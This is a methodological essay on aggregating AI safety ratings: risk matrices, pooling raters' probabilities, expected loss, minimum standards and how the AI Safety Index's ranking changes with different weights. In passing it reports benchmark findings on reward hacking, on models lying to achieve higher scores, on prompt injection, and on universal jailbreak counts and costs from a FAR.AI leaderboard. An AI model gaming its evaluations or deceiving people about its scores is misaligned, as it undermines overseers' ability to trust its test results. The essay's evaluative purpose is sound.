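Many industries put rare and common harms on one scale with a risk matrix. Its rows are probability classes, its columns are severity classes, and each cell's colour shows how urgent a risk is, usually from green through yellow to red. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to AI companies. They suggest adding "global" as a severity class above "catastrophic", and perhaps giving severity more weight than probability.

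The best-known criticism comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Better colouring can remove only some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three conditions for a consistent matrix, where the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity:

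- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A risk whose probability and severity both rise gradually cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as the grid allows, at the red and green ends.

Under these conditions, the row for the lowest probabilities and the column for the lowest severities must be green, and the next row and column cannot contain any red. The lowest probability class goes down to zero, so at every level of severity it includes risks with almost no expected harm, and none of its cells can be red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one possible colouring, with red in the cell for the highest probability and severity, yellow in the three cells around it, and green in the other five.

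This is a problem for using a matrix to rate tail risks, since a catastrophe in the lowest probability class has to be green however severe it is. Suppose the matrix divides probability and severity into equal thirds, with V's loss of 1,000 as the greatest severity. V's catastrophe is green under all three pooling rules. U's everyday harm is certain but only a hundredth as severe, so it is green too. Narrower classes for small probabilities would help separate the two systems, but the lowest class would still be green.

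Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" if the more probable hazards tend to be the less severe ones. The invented matrix below divides each axis into two classes at 0.5. A hazard is "medium" if either its probability or its severity is high, and "low" if neither is.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
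| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard 2 has the lowest rating but the highest expected harm. The probability and severity of each hazard in this example add up to 0.75. Among all such hazards, every one rated "low" has a higher expected harm than every one rated "medium", so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix. AI harms probably have a similar pattern, with small harms common and enormous ones rare, although the matrix need not rank them this badly.

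Risk matrices used in practice often fail even the basic conditions. An article in JPT, a petroleum industry journal, reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Koessler and Schuett point out that splitting a risk into more detailed ones also gives each part a lower rating. A company could turn one red risk into ten yellow ones by listing ten routes to the same catastrophe.

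Taggart and Wilke try to repair risk matrices for public hazard warnings by starting from probabilistic forecasts and adding scoring rules that can rank forecasters or warning systems by how well they predict. This seems promising for hazards that occur regularly, but it is much less useful for an AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to score.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

A publisher can avoid bounded scales and coloured cells by asking raters how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then pooling the probabilities and values separately to calculate an expected value. In the earlier example, averaging scores and weights separately put system N ahead of J, although both raters preferred J. Averaging probabilities and values separately can cause the same reversal.

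Suppose companies X and Y differ only in that X publishes its models' weights. In event E, open models spread control over AI among many people. Otherwise, control ends up with the few firms with the most computing power. Rater 1 wants control to spread and expects it will. Rater 2 fears what many people would do with control, but expects it to stay with a few firms.

| | Probability of E | Value of X over Y if E happens | Value of X over Y if E does not happen | Expected value of X over Y |
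|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Averages | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |

Both raters prefer X, but Y scores much higher on the averages. Pooling the probabilities differently would not change this, because the averaged value is −2 whether or not E happens.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, showed that this is a general problem. They assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to respect unanimous beliefs and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group's probabilities must then always be those of one particular member. In the example, adopting rater 1's probability of 0.9 would still not be enough to save X. The publisher would also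 have to give rater 1 more than eleven twelfths of the weight on values.

The publisher could instead let each rater calculate an expected value and then average the two results. This gives X a lead of 0.4 and respects the raters' agreement. But the publisher could no longer take its probabilities from experts and its values from the public, since each rater would use their own probabilities.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin questions whether a publisher should respect such an agreement. He imagines a poor country that could get a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons, which Mongin calls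 spurious unanimity. He argues that an international organisation should not fund the bridge on the strength of this agreement, because a shared preference is not a reason in itself.

The argument looks strong in the case of X and Y, where both raters prefer X only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the facts. If they agreed on the probability of E, rater 1 would prefer X only if that probability was above five sixths, and rater 2 only if it was below one sixth, so they could not both prefer X. At 0.5, both would prefer Y.

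Still, Mongin's argument does not justify choosing Y. He says spurious unanimity doesn't commit an observer to the opposite preference either, so a publisher that reports the −2 needs another justification for its averages. He also distinguishes respect for preferences from democratic sovereignty, under which a unanimous decision may bind a society even if the voters had different motives. The two raters' agreement on X may therefore deserve some respect if the publisher wants a settlement, but if it wants an estimate, it should look for evidence about E first.

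*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes a compromise by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which the group has to respect a unanimous preference only when the outcomes depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. The group can then average both probabilities and values without making anyone a dictator. Under this rule, the publisher would not have to follow the raters' agreement on X, because they disagree about the probability of E.

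Dietrich accepts averaging people's values but objects to averaging their probabilities because, as with the four raters' estimates, the result depends on whether they update before or after pooling. In his example, two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Averaging their values and probabilities gives the duel an expected value of −0.75, which counts against fighting. Both men then learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If they update their own probabilities before averaging, the duel's value is −0.19, but updating the averaged probabilities gives +0.08, which favours fighting. Pooling the probabilities with a geometric mean gives 0.01 either way. Dietrich proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the only method that always avoids this inconsistency is to average the values and pool the probabilities geometrically. This supports using the geometric mean,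 which made V look safest in the first example, though the ordinary mean may still be more accurate when raters hold rival theories.

Even agreement about a probability can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong.

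Something similar could happen on a safety panel. Suppose a system has two safeguards, and a catastrophe can happen only if both fail. One auditor finds that the first has failed, another finds that the second has failed, and each assumes that the other safeguard still works. Both would report a low probability of catastrophe, and any average of their answers would also be low, even though their combined findings show that nothing prevents one. In Mongin's example, the error disappears once the two people learn each other's answers. Auditors would probably need to share their evidence too, as the Delphi method allows.

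### Expected loss and extreme values

Expected loss is the most direct remedy for the limits of grades and matrices. The publisher multiplies the size of each possible catastrophe by its probability and adds the results to the everyday harm. A risk that is a thousand times larger counts a thousand times as much. The publisher needs a common unit of harm, which is hard to find when one harm is a billion people's lost privacy and the other is a million deaths. It also has to decide which of the most extreme and unlikely catastrophes to include.

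Suppose V's catastrophe can now have any size, and the chance of losing more than *L* units is 1/*L* for every *L* above 1. If the publisher counts any loss above a limit *M* as a loss of *M*, the expected loss from catastrophes is 1 + ln *M*, which grows without end as *M* rises. If the chance is 1/*L*² instead, the expected loss never exceeds 2. With V's 2 units of everyday harm included, the totals are:

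| Largest loss that the publisher counts | Expected harm if the chance is 1/*L* | Expected harm if the chance is 1/*L*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 23.7 | 4.0 |

U's expected harm is 10. With the thicker tail, V is barely safer than U if the publisher stops at losses of 1,000, and clearly more dangerous if it goes on to a million. With the thinner tail, V is safer wherever the publisher stops. Data on small incidents could not show which formula holds for losses of a million.

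The economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger version of this argument about climate change in 2009. He argued that limited data leave people unsure how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls, and that this uncertainty itself makes the tail of the probability distribution thick. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people come closer to losing everything. The expected loss is then infinite unless the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special assumptions about both the tail and people's attitude to extreme losses.

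Even when the expected loss is finite, changing an arbitrary limit can move the estimate from 9.9 to 23.7, which is enough to change a ranking. Refusing to count extreme losses does not solve this, because it also sets a limit. It would be better for a publisher of safety ratings to report the expected loss for several limits and for each rater's probabilities. If one system has the lower figure in nearly all of these calculations, the publisher has good grounds for ranking it first.

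### A priority table for AI safety benchmarks

A table for choosing which AI safety benchmarks to build shows how such calculations work. It starts from a list of risks by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which describes a median case for each risk and roughly estimates its probability and severity. Multiplying the two gives the expected severity. The researchers who extended the list then scored how well existing benchmarks detect each risk, from 0 to 10, and multiplied the expected severity by how far the score fell short of 10. They assessed more than 30 risks, including the six below. The gaps are calculated from the other two columns.

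| Risk | Expected severity | Gap in existing benchmarks | Need for a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds that reinforce existing views | 22.5 | 10 | 225 |
| Power concentration | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 16 | 7.25 | 116 |
| Loss of control of AI | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Mass unemployment | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Weakening of democracy | 10 | 6 | 60 |

The researchers call loss of control a point of no return with "potentially unbounded harm", yet its expected severity is only a third higher than that of one-sided social media feeds. One reason may be that the estimate uses a median case, which leaves out the worst outcomes. An expected loss should include every case, and for a risk like this the worst cases could account for most of the total.

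Loss of control comes only fourth for benchmarks, although it has the highest expected severity. The ranking may still be right, because the table measures the value of new tests, and another test is worth less where good ones exist. But a gap of 3 means existing methods scored 7 out of 10, though the researchers knew of hardly any work on the subject apart from one Anthropic report. Despite the ranking, they urged others to build more tests for loss of control. It would tie for first place if its expected severity were 75 instead of 30, and that factor of 2.5 is tiny compared with the disagreements between forecasters.

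The table also treats the risks as separate. A reader objected that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, every other risk would increase at once. One of the researchers agreed and suggested raising each probability to allow for this. That would correct the individual figures but would not show how likely several harms are to happen together.

### Minimum standards for catastrophic risk

A minimum standard removes the need for an exchange rate between catastrophes and everyday harm. If the publisher allows at most a 0.1% chance of the 1,000-unit loss, V fails under all three pooling rules. With a limit of 0.5%, V passes only under the geometric mean, and with a limit of 1%, it fails only under the mean. A minimum standard is therefore more stable than an expected loss only if the limit is far from the pooled estimates.

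The limit should also depend on the size of the loss. A 0.09% chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 0.9 units, but the same chance of losing a million is an expected loss of 900. A publisher that applied the same 0.1% limit to both systems would accept both and then rank them on everyday harm alone.

Companies currently set most of the limits in their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks rarely give quantitative thresholds, so outsiders can hardly tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can also override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Koessler and Schuett leave open how a company should decide how much risk to accept. A company that profits from releasing a system is poorly placed to decide this for everyone else, and a rating organisation has no obvious mandate to decide it either.

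How much risk is acceptable is mostly a question of values, so the people exposed to the risk have the best claim to decide it, probably through their governments. Experts could then turn that decision into requirements that outsiders can check, such as an emergency plan that independent testers have tried out. Raters who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe might still accept the same requirement, since someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both think a tested plan is worth its cost.

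A harder problem arises if no system passes. In the Summer 2026 Index, a minimum grade of D− for Existential Safety would exclude six of the nine companies, and a minimum of C− would exclude all nine. The publisher could lower the standard until some companies passed, but the standard would then depend on what the industry was already doing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised company frameworks for a similar fault, because companies need not apply them strictly when competitors lack similar practices.

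It would be more honest to report that every company failed. But a buyer or regulator still has to choose between them, and a company far below the standard would get no credit for moving closer to it. The publisher could rank the failing companies underneath the verdict, as long as it doesn't call the top one safe. It could also set several levels, so that a company could show progress before reaching the minimum.

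### Separate rankings

The publisher can also rank the systems separately on each kind of harm. V then ranks first for everyday harm and U for catastrophic risk, and nobody has to decide how much everyday harm is equivalent to a given amount of catastrophic risk.

A separate ranking for catastrophic risk also requires less agreement about probabilities. Suppose the four raters all think that a third system, W, is half as likely as V to cause the same catastrophe. Their estimates for W are 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.5% and 15%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all rank W as safer than V, although the raters still disagree just as much about how likely the catastrophe is. That disagreement matters only when the publisher compares catastrophic risk with something else, such as everyday harm.

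The drawback of publishing two rankings is that readers have to weigh the two kinds of harm themselves. A business choosing a chatbot may look only at everyday harm, because it would have to deal with those complaints itself, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Journalists may average a system's two positions, which would give both kinds of harm equal weight without anyone having defended that choice. If the publisher printed the minimum standard for catastrophic risk next to both rankings, readers who looked only at everyday harm would at least see that V had failed it.

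## Whether the ranking survives a change of weights, and what to publish

A publisher that prefers a single ranking to two separate ones should check how much that ranking depends on the weights, because a company's place means little if slightly different weights would change it.

### Four tests on a small example

The first test is whether one system dominates another, meaning it scores no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. If it does, no choice of weights can rank it below the other. The same is true if the scores are combined by taking the geometric mean, the worst score, or any other rule under which a better score never lowers the total.

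If neither system dominates, the publisher can calculate the weight at which they swap places. Suppose Y leads X by *g* points on one criterion, and X leads Y by *G* points on average across the others. If the other criteria share the remaining weight equally, the two systems tie when the first criterion has a weight of

*w* = *G* / (*G* + *g*).

In the invented example from the first section, A leads B by 2 points on everyday harms, and B leads A by 4 on catastrophe preparation. They tie when everyday harms has a weight of 4/6, or two thirds. This method is easy to explain to readers, but it varies only one weight at a time.

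Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis varies all the weights at once. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, describe how it works. A computer draws many sets of weights at random, ranks the systems with each set and records how often each system takes each place. If every weight on everyday harms from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the invented example gives these shares:

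| System | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| B | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| C | 33% | 22% | 44% |

All three systems come first equally often, but B never comes last. The method can also give the average of the weights that put each system first. The average weight on everyday harms is 0.83 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C, which shows readers what priorities would lead them to prefer each system.

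The shares depend on which weights the publisher draws. If it accepts only weights between 0.4 and 0.6, B comes first every time.

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings by counting the pairs that both put in the same order and the pairs that they put in opposite orders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and opposite rankings have a tau of −1. Lowering the weight on everyday harms from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the order from B, C, A to C, B, A. This reverses one of the three pairs, so tau is 0.33. Swapping two adjacent systems lowers tau by the same amount whether they are at the top or bottom of the ranking, and whether their scores are close or far apart.

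### The Summer 2026 Index with other weights

The same tests can show how stable the AI Safety Index is. The calculations below use the letter grades and overall scores that the Future of Life Institute published for nine companies in Summer 2026. The institute did not make these calculations itself.

The institute appears to round down, so each letter covers a band of scores that starts at the letter's own value. A D+ can mean anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7, and an F, which has the widest band, can mean anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Counting each of Meta's letters at the bottom of its band gives a total of 6.3, but Meta's overall score of 1.32 implies a total of about 7.9. The published grades do not show how the other 1.6 points are divided among the letters.

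This affects the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai is slightly ahead on published scores, 0.88 to 0.87, but averaging the letter values puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. Alibaba Cloud has the same letters as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in Governance and Accountability. Applying the dominance test to the letters would therefore suggest that no weights could put Z.ai ahead, although the institute's own equal weights do. Two companies with the same letter in a domain may have different scores there, and the tests have to allow for that.

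No choice of weights could bring another company into the top three, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than all six other companies in all six domains. The margin is sometimes a single step, such as Google DeepMind's C− against Meta's D+ for Governance and Accountability, but the grade bands do not overlap. This fixes the order within 18 of the 36 pairs of companies.

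The order within the top three is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads there, so OpenAI would come first if that domain had all the weight. The C+ band is 0.4 points wide, so OpenAI's lead must be smaller than that. Even with the largest possible lead, OpenAI would pass Anthropic only if Risk Assessment had about 57% of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other domains. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the same letter grades in Current Harms and Information Sharing, so Google DeepMind might be up to 0.3 points ahead in either domain. To take second place, it would need one of those domains to have at least 56% of the weight.

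A stricter test allows any weights as long as each domain gets at least some minimum *m*. If *S* is the sum of X's leads over Y across the six domains, and *g* is X's worst result in a single domain (negative if Y is ahead there), X's smallest possible lead is

*m* × *S* + (1 − 6*m*) × *g*.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, *S* is six times the gap between their overall scores, or 2.28, and *g* is at worst −0.4. If every domain gets at least 10% of the weight, Anthropic's smallest possible lead is 0.228 − 0.160, or about 0.07, and OpenAI's smallest possible lead over Google DeepMind is about 0.04. The order of the top three therefore stays the same however the remaining 40% is divided.

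The order of the other companies changes more easily. Meta has a D− for Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C−. At the letter values, Alibaba Cloud passes Meta once Current Harms carries about 39% of the weight and the other domains share the rest equally. Z.ai passes Meta at about 44%, or between 38% and 49% allowing for the bands. A reader who cares mainly about harm that is already happening could easily choose a weight in that range. xAI has a better grade for Risk Assessment than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It passes Z.ai when that domain carries 29% of the weight, and Alibaba Cloud at about 38%.

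The next table shows how often each company takes each place if all sets of weights are equally likely. It uses the letter values. Under these values, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind always take the first three places, in that order, and Mistral always comes last.

| Company | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90% | 3% | 7% | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 10% | 67% | 22% | – | – |
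| Z.ai | – | 7% | 53% | 40% | – |
| xAI | – | 22% | 18% | 46% | 14% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 14% | 86% |

These shares come from formulas, so they have no sampling error. The formula is simplest when one company leads another in only one domain. If it leads by *g* there and trails by *d*1, *d*2 and so on in the other domains, the share of weights that rank it higher is the product of *g*/(*g* + *d*) over those other domains. Z.ai leads Meta by 1.0 in Current Harms and trails by 1.3, 1.0, 0, 1.3 and 0.3 in the others, so it ranks higher under 1/(2.3 × 2.0 × 1 × 2.3 × 1.3), or 7%, of weights.

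Z.ai ranks above Meta in only 7% of the sets of weights, so Meta's lead looks secure, but a 44% weight on Current Harms reverses the order, and that is not an extreme view. The share is small because few of the sets give a particular domain that much weight. With six domains, the share of sets that give a particular domain more than *t* of the weight is (1 − *t*)^5. Only 3% give Existential Safety more than half, and about one in 100,000 give it more than 90%. The biosecurity specialist in the earlier examples, who puts 90% of the weight on catastrophe preparation, is therefore hardly represented. A publisher that knows its stakeholders have strong and opposing priorities should instead draw the weights from a survey of those stakeholders.

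The ranking also depends on where the scores lie within their bands, which is unknown. Suppose each company's domain scores all lie the same fraction of the way up their bands, with the fraction chosen to match its published overall score. Z.ai then ranks above Alibaba Cloud for 64% of the weights instead of none, and xAI ranks above Z.ai for 15% instead of 40%.

If Current Harms gets half the weight and the other domains get 10% each, Kendall's tau between the resulting order and the equal-weight order is 0.83 at the letter values. Tau is 0.89 when Risk Assessment gets half the weight instead, and 0.94 when Safety Frameworks does. Giving Existential Safety half the weight does not change the order.

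The order is unchanged largely because the published grades give so little information about how these companies compare, so it doesn't show that the Index is robust to disagreement about catastrophes. Six companies have an F for Existential Safety, and the top three are already ahead. With all the weight on that domain, the six would tie for fourth place, but their scores could still differ by as much as 0.7 points within the F band. In the most extreme case, this difference would put Z.ai ahead of Meta with about 49% of the weight on Existential Safety.

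The institute could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the 54 domain averages to two decimal places, as it already does for the overall scores.

The order also changed more between editions than it does under any of these weightings. Among the eight companies in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, five of 28 pairs swapped order, which gives a tau of 0.64. Part of that change may come from the new panel and indicators. The calculations here also don't account for the error from having so few raters.

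### A ranking of countries without fixed weights

Campello and colleagues tried to do without fixed weights. They reanalysed the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise Media ranks 62 countries by their AI capacity. The index is a weighted sum of seven dimensions, such as infrastructure, research and government strategy. Tortoise based the weights on how comprehensive its data were for each dimension, so a dimension could count for more because it was well documented, whether or not it was more important.

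Campello and colleagues ranked the countries with many sets of weights and then applied pairwise majority, with each set of weights as a voter.

They also replaced the weighted sum with the Choquet integral, a formula that allows criteria to interact. For two equally important criteria with scores *x* and *y* and an interaction of *I*, it is

(1 − |*I*|)/2 × (*x* + *y*) + |*I*| × *m*,

where *m* is the lower of the two scores if *I* is positive and the higher one if *I* is negative. Suppose a company scores 3 and 1, and the interaction has a size of 0.4. An ordinary average gives 2.0. The Choquet integral gives 1.6 if the interaction is positive, because the two criteria work best together, and 2.4 if it is negative, because either can largely replace the other.

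Campello and colleagues used correlations in the data to set the interactions. If countries that score well on one dimension also tend to score well on another, the method treats the two as partly redundant. They found such correlations and report that their final rankings stay close to those produced with varied weights.

That closeness is partly built in, because the final rankings come from the same kind of variation. The method avoids tying a country's place to one disputed set of weights, but someone still has to decide which sets to draw. If all sets are equally likely, every criterion gets the same average weight, so splitting a criterion in two doubles its influence.

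Treating correlated criteria as substitutes could do harm in a safety rating. Monitoring and emergency planning, for instance, may be highly correlated across companies even though each is of little use without the other. The Choquet integral with a negative interaction would give too high a score to a company that had only one of the two. Experts would have to decide which criteria can replace each other, since that can't be inferred from correlations.

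### Why broader ratings are less stable

The top three companies in the Index keep their lead over the others when the weights change because they are ahead in all six domains. In the invented example, the two criteria rank the three systems in opposite orders, and any of them can come first depending on the weights. In general, the more the rankings differ between criteria, the more the overall ranking depends on how the publisher combines them.

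In 2024, the machine-learning researchers Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found this pattern in benchmarks that combine many tasks. They treated the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. The more the tasks disagreed about the order of the models, the more the overall ranking changed after trivial changes to the benchmark.

Gray Swan's results from late 2026 suggest that safety tests have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking, according to iAfrica, but two Google DeepMind models did best on prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also says that performance can vary significantly with the type of test. An average of the two tests would depend heavily on their weights.

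Some tests do agree. Of the four newest models on Gray Swan's front page in early December, three have results there for the same three benchmarks:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Lower figures are better, so GPT-6.2 Astra dominates the other two on these tests. But the first two benchmarks measure almost the same thing, resistance to attempts to get help with a weapon, so their agreement adds little evidence.

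A publisher could make its ranking very stable by choosing six criteria that all measure the same thing. Adding a criterion for catastrophes will usually make the ranking less stable, because preparing for them takes different work from reducing everyday harm, but the broader ranking may still be better. Stability is a reason to trust a ranking only if the criteria cover what people care about and could have produced different orders.

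### One list or several tiers

A single list is the easiest form to read and quote. Stelling and colleagues, for example, report that SaferAI's results run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. But a list makes every gap between places look the same. In the Summer 2026 Index, third place leads fourth by 0.69 points, and no weights can reverse that order, while fifth leads sixth by 0.01 points, a gap that depends on rounding. Printing the scores next to the places helps, but news reports often repeat only the places.

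Tiers group companies that the evidence cannot reliably rank against each other. The Index supports two tiers, because its top three companies rank above the other six under any weights. Fixed cut-offs work less well because a tiny change in score can change a company's grade, as when OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C. The publisher should put the boundaries where the order holds when the weights change, even if the tiers differ in size.

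Some test results fall into tiers without any weighting. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports on a test of four models against 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the search had cost more than $14,200 without finding any.

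FAR.AI left the two best models tied instead of looking for a tie-breaker. It also published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, and stressed that meeting it does not make a model secure. Publishing both tiers and a minimum standard seems sensible, because readers cannot tell from the tiers alone whether even the top one is good enough.

Tied models can still differ in safety, though. If the 1,500 attacks were a random sample of possible ones, finding no universal jailbreak would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 0.2%, and one model's rate could be far higher than the other's. Ranking models separately also leaves out how they affect each other. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the danger to the public may depend more on the least protected of the capable models than on the average or the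 best.

### Only the comparisons that hold

A publisher can go further than tiers and report only the comparisons that hold for every set of weights it accepts. For the Index, requiring at least 10% on each domain settles 26 of the 36 pairs, wherever the true scores lie within their bands. The settled pairs leave these places open:

| Company | Published place | Places still possible |
|---|---|---|
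| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4–8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4–8 |
| xAI | 7 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7–9 |

This is probably the most honest way to present the Index as a single ranking. Readers can see that Mistral's last place is less certain than Anthropic's first, and that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are indistinguishable. Some of the ranges would narrow if the institute published the exact domain scores.

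A table of ranges doesn't show how far apart the companies are, and readers may take two companies with the same range to be equally safe when the evidence only fails to show which is safer. The ranges also depend on which weights the publisher accepts. If domains have no minimum weight, the order is certain only for the 18 pairs that match one of the top three companies with one of the rest. But someone who wants to put 90% of the weight on Existential Safety could fairly object that a 10% minimum for every domain excludes their view.

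A publisher using many criteria that rank the systems differently might find that almost no comparisons hold when the weights change. It would then have little to publish, but a full ranking would be misleading.

### Weights set by the reader

An interactive table could let readers choose the weights and see how the order changes. This would accommodate disagreement about priorities better than any average, and it would show readers whether their own priorities affect the ranking. For the Index, most readers would find that their choice of weights makes no difference to the top three.

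However, to set meaningful weights with sliders marked "importance", readers would need to know what the bottom and top of each scale stand for, as in swing weighting. They could also change only the weights that the publisher makes available. In the Index, each reviewer's weights on the indicators within a domain would stay hidden, so a reader who cared most about whistleblowing could raise the weight on governance but not on whistleblowing itself.

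In the invented example, the developers of A, B and C could also each use such a tool to choose weights that put their own system first, and then advertise the result. The publisher could make this harder by showing, next to any custom ranking, the share of accepted weights that give the same winner. It would also need to choose the sliders' starting position carefully, because many readers will never move them.

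### Results by criterion

The publisher can also keep the criteria separate. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a proposed benchmark for robots. They hold that no single measure of safety can cover whether a robot stays under proper control, and they define seven dimensions, such as whether it uses only the abilities it is permitted to use and how quickly a person can override it. A robot can complete its task while failing on several of these. Some of the measures are times and others are rates, so adding them up would require deciding how to weigh seconds against violations.

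Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker takes this approach for AI models. By early December 2026 it had 78 model reports, and its front page gave no overall score. Twelve of the tracker's 17 benchmarks were new ones that Gray Swan (2026) developed with the chip company NVIDIA.

Readers who want an overall judgement have to make it themselves, and gaps in the data make that harder. At that time, the two benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse covered 54 models, but the one for reward hacking covered only 20. GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon had eight. Averaging each model's available results would mean comparing different sets of tests, and a model could look better just because it had no results on the hard ones.

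Each separate result also depends on choices, such as how many attempts an attacker is assumed to make. The chemical benchmark reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, which is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a ratio of about four. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 76% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra, a ratio of about 1.3. Independence is a simplification, but iAfrica reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. For a catastrophic risk, where one success may be enough, the figure for a persistent attacker is arguably more relevant.

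Outsiders can't check everything either, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. The company also has commercial ties to the industry it tests, since it runs private evaluations for AI labs, though it says it funds the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control. NVIDIA helped develop most of the benchmarks and makes models that the tracker covers. There is no sign that this helped NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst published result on prompt injection, at 94.3%.

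Some publishers rank models by one criterion and print the score on another next to it. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs harmful requests about weapons, terrorism and crime with similar harmless ones. It ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and gives the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests in parentheses. Because that rate doesn't affect the order, a model that refused everything would share first place, and only the figure in parentheses would show that it was useless.

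### A narrower scope

Publishers can also reduce disagreement by leaving out the harms that people disagree about. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranking, retired in January 2025, covered only harm that the company considered "universally recognized as problematic". The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched in December 2026, is similarly limited to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

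This makes a single score easier to defend, since hardly anyone thinks a model should help with a chemical weapon or the abuse of a child. But the underlying list of risks has five areas, and the first edition leaves out three: data protection, human–AI interaction and bias. Those areas therefore have a weight of zero in a score that readers may take to cover safety as a whole. Artificial Analysis is open about the omission and plans to add the three areas later.

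The selection also reflects who took part in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies developed the list of risks. Industry partners then identified the harms of most concern. Members of the public might have chosen differently. The announcement of the index opens with recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but the index's tests measure which requests a model refuses, not what it does when working on its own. Gray Swan, by contrast, treats loss of control as one of its four catastrophic risks.

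Even with a narrow scope, Artificial Analysis needs weights to balance refusals against helpful answers. Suppose one model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and answers 70% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. The first ranks higher only if refusals have more than about 71% of the weight, so two people who condemn the same harms could still disagree about which model should come first.

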